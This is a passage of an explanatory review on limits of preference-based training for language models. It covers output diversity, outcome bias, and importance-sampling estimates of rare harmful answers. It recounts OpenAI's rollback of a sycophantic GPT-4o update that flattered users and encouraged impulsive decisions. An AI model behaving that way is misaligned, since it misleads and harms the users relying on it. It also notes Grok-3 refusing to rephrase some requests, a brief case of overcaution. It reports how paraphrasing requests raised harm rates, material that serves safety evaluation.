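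Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects such disagreements better than a reward model does. In another of their examples, the raters belong to three groups of nearly equal size. Each group has one strong preference, and together the three preferences form a cycle. Suppose the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward always gives the same answer, and a small change in group sizes can switch it to a different one. The equilibrium policy gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, and these probabilities change only slightly when the group sizes do.

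A more general argument comes from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*. They ask which measures of a policy's quality use only the information in preference data, and they impose two conditions. First, if the prompt, the policy's output and the rival's output are all fixed, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the policy's output. Second, the measure must weight prompts and outputs by how often they occur. They prove that only one family of measures meets both conditions:

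the average of h( P(y beats y₀) )

where y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from a chosen rival and h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If h converts the probability to log odds and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, it equals the average reward plus a constant, so standard RLHF belongs to the same family.

The theorem shows how little the choices determine. The noisy rater from earlier chooses the good answer over the steady one 73% of the time and the disaster over the steady one 0.1% of the time. The gambling policy's ordinary win rate is 73% and its average log odds are positive, so both measures put it first. The steady policy would come first if h assigned a low enough value to a 0.1% chance of winning, but the choices give no reason to prefer that h. Zhang and Ranganath's result is about choices alone, so it doesn't conflict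 with Whitfill and Slocum's argument for asking raters how much better an answer is.

The equilibrium also doesn't depend on how bad an output is. If policy B's lowest number changes from 1 to −1,000, its average falls from 5 to about −329, but it wins and loses the same comparisons. If A, B and C were the only policies available, the equilibrium would still use each of them a third of the time. With only the steady policy and the gambling one available, it would use only the gambling one. Nash learning solves the problem that cycles cause for reward models, but it does so without any information about severity.

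The choice of h can matter even if the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices perfectly. In a third example from Munos and colleagues, three outputs have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and a constraint forces the policy to give the worst output exactly twice as often as the best. Mixing the worst and best outputs gives an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle one, but the middle output wins 50.5% of comparisons against the mixture. Without the constraint, always giving the best output would maximize both average score and win rate. A strong KL penalty can act as such a constraint.

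So far, the choice between these objectives seems to matter less in practice than whether training succeeds. Zhang and Ranganath trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with three versions of h, four weights for the KL penalty and three ways of estimating preferences. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the trained models' win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. No version of h was consistently best, and using the exact preferences of the simulated judge didn't reliably help. The training loss predicted the win rate better than any of these choices. These experiments measured success by win rate, so they could not have detected a policy that won often and occasionally did great harm.

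### Good decisions and good luck

When an agent acts in the world, the result of an episode depends partly on luck. One trading agent can make a reckless bet and profit, while another makes a sensible investment and loses money. A rater who watches one episode from each may rate the reckless agent higher because it was lucky.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two ways of judging a stretch of behavior. Training methods usually assume that raters judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards within that stretch. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket was a good decision if the ticket won. The alternative is regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

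regret = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

V*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The best action has zero regret, even if its outcome is bad.

Regret also accounts for what is likely to happen after a clip ends. In one illustration, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a wall, and another shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher partial return because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash hasn't happened yet, but the scraped car has the lower regret.

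To show how luck affects comparisons, Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that pays 0 and a risky one that has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The rater is noiseless:

| A win pays | Better action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Risky (average +0.5) | Win, then safe, then loss | Win and loss tie, then safe |
| 9 | Safe (risky averages −0.5) | Win, then safe, then loss | Safe, then win and loss tie |

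Raters who judge by partial return produce the same data in both cases, even though the better action differs. If they judge by regret instead, single episodes are enough to identify the better action. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from raters who judge by regret, a developer can always recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the raters are noiseless.

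This works only because the rater knows the odds. Someone who can calculate that a shortcut fails disastrously once in a thousand attempts doesn't need to see it fail, but raters of a new AI system usually don't know the odds. Regret also doesn't solve the running example, because it measures only the action the policy took, not the others it might have taken. The good answer is the best possible response to the prompt and has zero regret, so it still beats the steady answer, and the gambling policy still wins 99.9% of the time.

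### Evidence about how people judge

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online. Participants learned to steer a delivery van across a grid, with all rewards expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a small amount. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, the team was left with 1,812 choices from 50 people.

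The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for partial return. When data was scarce, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With enough data, both models produced near-optimal policies.

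However, the van always moved as directed, so the experiment involved no luck. The results are evidence that people consider where a route starts and ends, but they don't show whether people can ignore a fortunate outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the developer asks the question. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, describes the regret model as a better description of human preferences but not a universal one.

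*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) objects that the regret model works only if the rater's beliefs about the environment are correct. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to some treasure. The rater will favor moving left, and an algorithm that assumes regret will infer that the rater values something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's own estimate of future reward to the partial return. This method treats the estimate as a belief, separate from the rater's goals, and in their simulations it recovered the goals even when the beliefs were wrong. It doesn't remove the effect of luck, however, because in the choice between the safe and risky actions no reward follows the first step, so the bootstrapped return is the same as the partial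 return.

Psychologists have tested the effect of luck more directly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to judge the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, and both the physician and the students knew that 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

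A later experiment used simple bets, which gave raters less reason to suspect that the decision-maker knew something more. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble scored 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. His decision to take the $200 also scored higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery test with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person saw only one outcome, like a rater who sees a single episode. Average ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64, although that estimate is much less precise. Asking raters to ignore luck may therefore not be enough. *Influencing Humans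 to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training raters and redesigning the comparison screen so that raters' choices fit whichever preference model the developer has adopted.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know the odds, because bad outcomes are more common after bad decisions. Most raters of AI systems don't know the odds, so they can reasonably consider outcomes, but one episode is weak evidence about a policy.

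Judging by outcomes is also less harmful when ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is. A rater who scores each result of the risky action at its true value gives it an average of +0.5 when a win is worth 11 and −0.5 when a win is worth 9, so over enough episodes the average ratings will rank the two actions correctly.

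## Preferences about the mix of outputs

Even perfectly accurate ratings of every output can miss people's preferences about the mix of outputs a policy produces. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that generates pictures from the prompt "a software engineer". A rater may have no preference between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman, but still object to a model that generates a man every time. Variety in story plots and fairness in a random draw raise the same problem, because no single output has these properties.

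### Why no score can express a preference for balance

Suppose a developer prefers a policy that draws men and women equally often to one that always draws a man and to one that always draws a woman. If a policy draws a woman with probability p, its average score is

p · r(woman) + (1 − p) · r(man)

This average lies between the two scores. If the scores are equal, every value of p does equally well. If they differ, the best policy always draws the higher-scoring picture. So no choice of scores gives the balanced policy a higher average than both of the others.

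The developer's preference breaks independence, the condition that mixing two policies with the same third policy must not reverse their order. One of the one-sided policies must be at least as good as the other, so suppose it is the all-men policy. Mixing each of them half-and-half with the all-men policy leaves the all-men policy unchanged and turns the all-women policy into the balanced one. Independence then requires the all-men policy to be at least as good as the balanced policy, which the developer denies.

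Defenders of independence usually reply that such cases describe the outcomes in too little detail. Someone with one concert ticket and two equally deserving friends may prefer tossing a coin to picking either friend. If winning the ticket in a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it through favoritism, this preference is consistent with independence. This reply may save the axiom, but it doesn't help a rater of single outputs, because a picture of a man looks the same whether the policy that produced it is balanced or lopsided. Having raters judge larger outputs can help. If a product shows four pictures at once, a rater can score their variety, but this doesn't address balance across separate requests.

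A preference for even treatment across prompts causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer would accept a chatbot that mocks both of two rival parties or neither, but not one that mocks only one of them. Whitfill and Slocum's score is a sum over prompts, so mocking both parties beats mocking party A alone only if a joke about party B scores higher than a refusal. But mocking neither beats mocking party B alone only if the refusal scores higher than the joke. These can't both be true, so no set of scores can express the developer's objection to a slant.

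A goal can have a best policy even when no score expresses the goal. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) prove in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that a best policy exists whenever preferences are complete, transitive and "consistent", a weaker form of independence. One of their examples ranks any policy with no chance of an unacceptable event above every policy with some chance of it, however small, and no average of scores reproduces that ranking.

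Colaço Carr and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the balanced pictures, because a strict preference for a mix violates consistency too. The theorem also guarantees an optimal policy that never randomizes, which conflicts with such a preference. A best policy still exists in the picture example, where the developer can choose p = 0.5. But Colaço Carr and colleagues also construct a case without consistency in which no policy is optimal at every stage of an episode, so a best policy isn't guaranteed in general.

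### The entropy of one sample

Entropy measures variety in bits, as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. Counting only whether a picture shows a man or a woman, the balanced policy has an entropy of 1 bit and the all-men policy has 0. A single picture also has an entropy of 0, whichever policy drew it. Computing the entropy of a million pictures one at a time and averaging the results would therefore give 0 for both policies. The variety appears only if someone pools pictures before measuring it:

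| Pictures in each batch | Average entropy within a batch from the balanced policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.50 bits |
| 4 | 0.78 bits |
| 10 | 0.92 bits |
| All outputs, weighted by probability | 1 bit |

Convex reinforcement learning studies goals of this kind, which depend on the whole distribution of an agent's behavior and aren't a sum of rewards. For an ordinary reward, scoring each batch and averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the batches and scoring the average. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two results can differ when the goal is to maximize entropy, imitate an expert or avoid risk, so the best policy by one calculation may be poor by the other. Their upper bound on the resulting loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so four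 times as many episodes halve it, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

Which calculation is right depends on how people use the system. Mutti and colleagues mention a trading strategy that an investor can run only once, so the performance of that single run matters. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten story ideas cares about the variety of those ten. Gender balance across pictures generated for millions of users is a property of the whole policy.

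Scoring sets of outputs solves the problem only if the score depends on how a set's members combine. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a set's score is the average of its members' scores, training on sets reduces exactly to training on single outputs. A pair of pictures could instead score 1 if it shows a man and a woman, and 0 otherwise. A policy that draws women with probability p then averages 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5.

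*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) notes that one can always rewrite a set score as a score for one output by averaging over the other outputs that might accompany it. But the rewritten score depends on the policy. In the example, if the policy draws a woman with probability p, a picture of a woman scores 1 − p, the chance that the other picture shows a man. If the policy draws women 10% of the time, a woman scores 0.9 and a man 0.1, so training makes women more common. At 50% both score 0.5, so training favors neither. A rater could give these scores only if they knew how often the policy draws each kind of picture.

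Orney and colleagues score sets of answers to keep a model trying different ways of solving mathematics problems. Their procedure draws several answers to a problem, forms subsets and scores each subset by its average reward times its diversity. Another language model measures diversity by grouping the answers by strategy. Each answer's training signal is the average score of the subsets that contain it, relative to the average for all subsets, so a wrong answer can receive a positive signal if its approach is unusual enough. On mathematics tests, this raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct by up to 20%. The same procedure could train on human judgments of sets, if developers had them.

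### Training on comparisons between groups

Wang and colleagues start from such judgments. In their method, the training data records which of two groups of outputs is better. They extend direct preference optimization (DPO), which gives each output an implied score

s(y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

which is positive if the trained policy π gives the output more often than the reference policy π₀ does. Multi-sample DPO (mDPO) minimizes

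−log σ( average s(y) in the preferred group − average s(y) in the rejected group )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With one output in each group, this is ordinary DPO. A second version, mIPO, extends a related method called IPO. It takes the difference between the two groups' average log ratios, without the factor β, and minimizes

(difference − 1/(2τ))²

so the setting τ determines how large a difference training aims for.

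Both losses use the average over a whole group, but each training step estimates it from only k outputs, which biases the estimate of the loss. For example, if the true difference is on target but the estimated difference is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the squared error is always 1 when it should be 0. For mIPO, Wang and colleagues correct this by subtracting each group's sample variance divided by k, which makes the estimate of the loss unbiased. The logistic function in mDPO has no equally simple correction, so its estimate remains biased, but the bias shrinks as k grows. In a simulation, the unbiased estimate was more accurate than the biased one for small samples, and they performed similarly for large ones.

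They tested the method on three kinds of mix:

- **Random integers.** Llama 3-8B, a small language model, strongly favored the number 7 when asked for a random number. The team trained it on about 3,000 pairs of groups, preferring evenly spread numbers to uneven ones.
- **Story genres.** For each of more than 8,000 story prompts, the preferred group contained five stories by Llama 3-8B, which the team had asked for in five different genres. The rejected group contained five stories by the older Llama 2-7B, with no genre requested.
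- **Pictures of people at work.** For each occupation, the preferred group had six pictures, one for each combination of two genders and three races. The rejected pictures came from the original image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Measure | Trained on single outputs | Trained on groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random integers: share of prompts with the more even spread | DPO 20%, IPO 5% | mDPO 80%, mIPO 95% |
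| Genres: divergence from an even mix (lower is better) | DPO 0.170, IPO 0.125 | mDPO 0.142, mIPO 0.050 |
| Pictures: gender diversity (maximum 0.5) | DPO 0.283 | mDPO 0.353 |
| Pictures: racial diversity (maximum 0.67) | DPO 0.447 | mDPO 0.516 |

The genre results are for groups of five. With groups of three, mDPO did slightly better, at 0.126, and mIPO did worse, at 0.094. The diversity index for pictures is the chance that two random pictures for the same occupation fall into different categories. A gender score of 0.353 corresponds to a split of about 77 to 23, and the original model's score of 0.110 corresponds to about 94 to 6. Group training helped, but the pictures were still far from balanced.

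### Why group training still changes the mix

The loss can't represent the preference that motivates it, because a group's implied score is the average of its members' scores. Hamid and colleagues show that this case is equivalent to ordinary training. Suppose that, in the data, a mixed pair of pictures beats a pair of men and a pair of women equally often. The best fit then gives men and women the same score, and the policy keeps the reference policy's proportions of men and women, however skewed they are.

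The mix changes in the experiments because the rejected groups lean in one direction. Suppose that half of the preferred pictures show women, compared with 10% of the rejected ones. The difference between the groups' average scores is then

(0.5 − 0.1) × (s(woman) − s(man))

so training raises the score of women. Nothing in the mDPO loss stops this at 50%, because the loss keeps falling as women become more common. The mIPO loss does have a stopping point, but in this example it falls at 50% only if τ is about 0.57. At 0.1, the value used in the random-number experiment, the ideal policy would draw about 30,000 women for every man.

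Real training runs end long before that, and other parts of the set-up favor balance. In the random-number experiment, Wang and colleagues added a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred outputs. This term is highest when the model matches the frequencies in the preferred groups. In the picture experiment, ordinary supervised training on the balanced set had already raised gender diversity from 0.110 to 0.318, and mDPO then raised it only to 0.353.

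Some of the advantage of groups is unrelated to the mix. In a test on general instructions, Wang and colleagues labeled every answer from a larger model as better than every answer from a smaller one, which is true on average but often wrong for a particular pair. Larger groups helped there because averaging reduces the effect of wrong labels. When GPT-4o judged the comparisons instead, they found no advantage for groups over single samples. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) also compares sets, but it sorts outputs into accepted and rejected sets by their individual scores or labels, so its data contains no preferences about the mix.

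Scores on single outputs can still steer a policy to a chosen mix. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the recipe for training with a KL penalty. If each output's reward is

β · log( target probability / reference probability )

the best policy matches the target exactly. With β at 0.5 and a reference policy that draws 10% women, pictures of women need a bonus of about 1.1 points to reach an even split. Applied to a model that is already balanced, the same bonus would produce 90% women. The bonus corrects one model's habits and doesn't measure what the pictures are worth. A rater who is indifferent between the pictures would never give it, so the developer has to calculate it from known frequencies.

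In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman proposed stating the frequencies directly. The developer specifies how often outputs should have some feature, and the method looks for the policy that meets this target while departing least from the reference policy. The solution is again the reference policy adjusted by a score on single outputs, but the target frequency determines the size of that score. People can state a preference about the distribution without having to rate one picture above another that they consider equally good.

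### How much training narrows a model's output

Equal scores leave the reference policy's proportions unchanged, but small differences in score can change them greatly. When β is 0.1, a half-point gap between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 150. To counter this, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward.

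Reward models may well score equally good answers differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores agreed less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is a statistical effect, because correlations fall when the range of ratings is narrow.

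To find out when models lose variety, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared successive versions of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released the result of each training stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learns to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. The changes below are percentages of the original model's diversity:

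| Version | Training on example answers | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training reduced output diversity in both Think and Instruct, but imitating example answers reduced it more. Think's examples came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. Instruct's training started from the Think model after Think's first training stage, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the example sources. Six other versions skipped both kinds of training and kept 93% of the original diversity on average.

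Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on a set of basic programming problems and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. Creative writing is a clearer example of single outputs improving while the set gets worse. By one measure, 16 stories from the original model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

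Jiang and colleagues found similar repetition in 25 leading models, each of which answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and two produced the same motto word for word. The paper doesn't identify the cause, and it can't show that preference training is responsible because it doesn't compare models before and after that training.

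Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so even answers with different ideas have a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the original comparison with answers to unrelated requests suggested. Neither team has a usable sample of human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether people's answers would be more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus and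 might also choose it often.

They also found that models can produce more variety than they do by default. With the strongest rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, a larger share of all answers couldn't be classified, and the number of distinct ideas didn't increase significantly.

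### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The tests in which the update did well mostly assessed replies or conversations separately. In its trial with a small group of users, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy.

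Some expert testers had vague concerns about a change in the model's tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward based on users' thumbs ratings, had each looked beneficial on their own but may have caused the problem together. The company believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

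Sycophancy is partly a property of a model's mix of outputs. Praise may be the right reply to a good business plan, but a user who sees only that reply can't tell whether the model would have praised a bad plan too. A tester could check by submitting the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and comparing the verdicts. But the failure was also visible in single replies, since encouraging someone's impulsive decision is harmful whatever the model tells other people. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, so some of the ratings were probably poor judgments of the replies themselves.

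After the rollback, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' qualitative judgments, even when the results of user trials look good.

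## Rare harmful outputs to a single prompt

Some harms are obvious in a single output but so rare that the people checking a policy never see one. If a policy gives a harmful answer to a prompt with probability p, one sample misses the harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The gambling policy gives its disastrous answer once in 1,000 times, so a rater who reads 20 answers will miss it 98% of the time. A rater would have to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

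| Rate of harm | Chance of seeing it in 20 samples | In 1,000 | In 10,000 | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | >99.9% | >99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 63% | >99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 1% | about 3 million |

### What a clean record establishes

The same formula gives a limit on the rate when n samples contain no harm at all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

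p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, as long as there were more than 30 patients.

If a model gives 3,000 harmless answers to a prompt, an evaluator can rule out harmful-output rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce 3,000 harmless answers less than 5% of the time. The rate could still be above zero, and the probability that it is below 1 in 1,000 isn't necessarily 95%, because that probability depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand. If similar models fail on this prompt about once in 500 answers, luck becomes a more plausible explanation for the result.

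The limit is also a poor estimate of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can lead to bad decisions later. For example, an evaluator who sees 3,000 clean answers and assumes a disaster rate of 1 in 1,000 will value the gambling policy at −4.0 and reject it. If the true rate were 1 in a million, the policy would be worth about 0.995 and beat the steady one.

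*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper limits makes them more pessimistic than their stated 5%. With 10,000 clean answers to each of 100 prompts, the limit for each prompt is 3 in 10,000. Pooling all million answers gives a limit 100 times lower, 3 in a million, for the average rate across the prompts, but any one prompt could still have a rate close to 3 in 10,000.

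Selecting a policy for its clean record can make it look safer than it is. If a developer takes 3,000 samples from each of 100 policies that all fail once in 1,000 answers on average, about five will have a clean record by luck, and any of those five would still fail at the same rate. A clean record also covers only the prompt, model version and sampling settings tested, and only harms that the rater can recognize.

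### One answer against 10,000

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a single answer can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, without trying to get around the safety training. For each request, each model gave one greedy answer, choosing the most probable token at every step, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A small language model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the team counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

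| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but no longer did after 1,000 samples per request. All five models tested are small and have downloadable weights, so the percentages don't apply to today's leading systems.

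Counting the requests that get at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples doesn't measure how often a model gives harmful answers, because each request counts once whether the model answers it harmfully one time or 10,000 times. Suppose there are 100 requests. Model A gives harmful answers to ten of them half the time and never to the rest. Model B gives harmful answers to all 100, but on average only once in 1,000 samples. After 10,000 samples per request, A has failed on 10 requests and B on practically all 100, but A's average rate of harm is 5%, 50 times B's 0.1%. Comparing the models' rates requires estimating p, the probability of a harmful answer, for each request.

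### Estimating the rate with a less safe model

Sampling from the model itself is an expensive way to estimate a small p, because nearly all of the samples are harmless. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that produces the harm more often and then corrects for the difference. The second model is called the proposal. Their procedure has five steps:

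1. Make a less safe version of the target model by adjusting its internal activations, so that it refuses less often.
2. Use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that should give the most precise estimates.
3. Draw k answers to a request from this proposal.
4. Have the judge mark each answer as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
5. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal, add up the weights and divide by k.

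With π for the target and q for the proposal, the estimate for a prompt x is

(1/k) · Σ [ π(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x) ] · h(x, yᵢ)

A harmful answer comes up with probability q under the proposal and contributes π/q when it does, so on average it contributes π, its probability under the target. The estimate is therefore correct on average, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer the target can.

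For example, suppose the target refuses a request 99.9% of the time, insults the user 0.02% of the time and gives dangerous advice 0.08% of the time. The true rate of harm is 0.001. The proposal refuses 50% of the time, insults the user 10% of the time and gives dangerous advice 40% of the time. An insult then has a weight of 0.0002/0.1 = 0.002, and dangerous advice has a weight of 0.0008/0.4 = 0.002. In 500 samples from the proposal, about 250 answers are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 500 = 0.001. If the 500 samples came from the target itself, the chance of seeing no harm would be 61%.

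For most requests, the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10–20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The team also tested the method on sycophancy and made-up facts in two of the models, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each problem. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage for sycophancy, the rarer problem.

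Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could also study how rewording a request changes the rate of harmful answers. They asked Grok-3, another language model, for 25 innocent paraphrases of each request, and it refused to rephrase four of the requests. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700 with the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such increases, because some estimates are high by chance. But direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests confirmed a large effect: 100 samples of Llama-3.1-8B included a harmful answer for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The rate for one exact wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a question that people can phrase in many ways.

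### When the proposal misses a harm

The method depends on the proposal producing the same harms as the target, in roughly the same proportions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show this with a formula for the variance of the estimate. Dividing by the square of the true rate gives

(relative error)² = (1/k) · [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

Here r is the fraction of the proposal's answers that are harmful. D measures how differently the two models divide their harmful answers among the possible harms, and is zero if the proposal makes every harm more common by the same factor. In the example, r is 0.5 and D is 0, so 500 samples give a typical error of 4.5%. Direct sampling would need about 500,000 samples for the same error.

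Suppose that the proposal still gives harmful answers half the time, but nearly all of them are insults, and it gives dangerous advice only once in 1,000 answers. D rises to about 319 and the typical error to 113%, which is little better than the 141% for direct sampling. In 61% of runs, no dangerous advice appears. Every harmful answer is then an insult with the same small weight, and the estimate is about 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. Nothing in the sample would reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample cannot be used to confirm that the proposal covers unobserved harms.

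Angell and colleagues mix some of the target's own probabilities into the proposal at each token, so that the proposal can produce anything the target can. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so even a ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of about 0.00003. To limit this effect, they can also switch to sampling from the target after the first part of the answer, which makes all the remaining ratios 1.

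Angell and colleagues' method can fail when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) later used it to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces a highly toxic story, with an error of 3%. They then lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the same samples. The true rate rose from about 4 to 29 in 100,000, but the estimate rose only to 12, an error of 58%. The proposal had specialized in highly toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted.

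Liu and colleagues' alternative starts many answers from the target, without a second model, and pauses them at several points. It then copies unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward harm and drops some of the others. Each answer carries a share of the total probability, and copies split their original's share, so the harmful answers' shares add up to the correct total on average. When they reused samples in the same way, the best versions had an error of 1–2%. But on another story prompt, with a rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

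They also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, averaging five runs of 1,024 samples each. For disinformation requests, Angell and colleagues' method had an error of 31%, and their own had an error of 14%. This comparison is less informative about rare harms because the true rate was 2.6%, which is high enough that direct sampling with the same number of samples would typically be off by only about 9%.

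### Errors in the judge and the reference

All these methods estimate how often an automatic judge would label the target's answers harmful. Importance sampling reproduces the judge's mistakes, and drawing more samples doesn't remove them. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, then after 10,000 samples per request, a model that always refuses will appear to have given at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests.

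Such errors probably don't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same judge flagged answers from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of requests. Even if all of those flags were false alarms, the judge's error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000 answers. The same rate would account for about 18% of requests with Llama, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's style of refusal.

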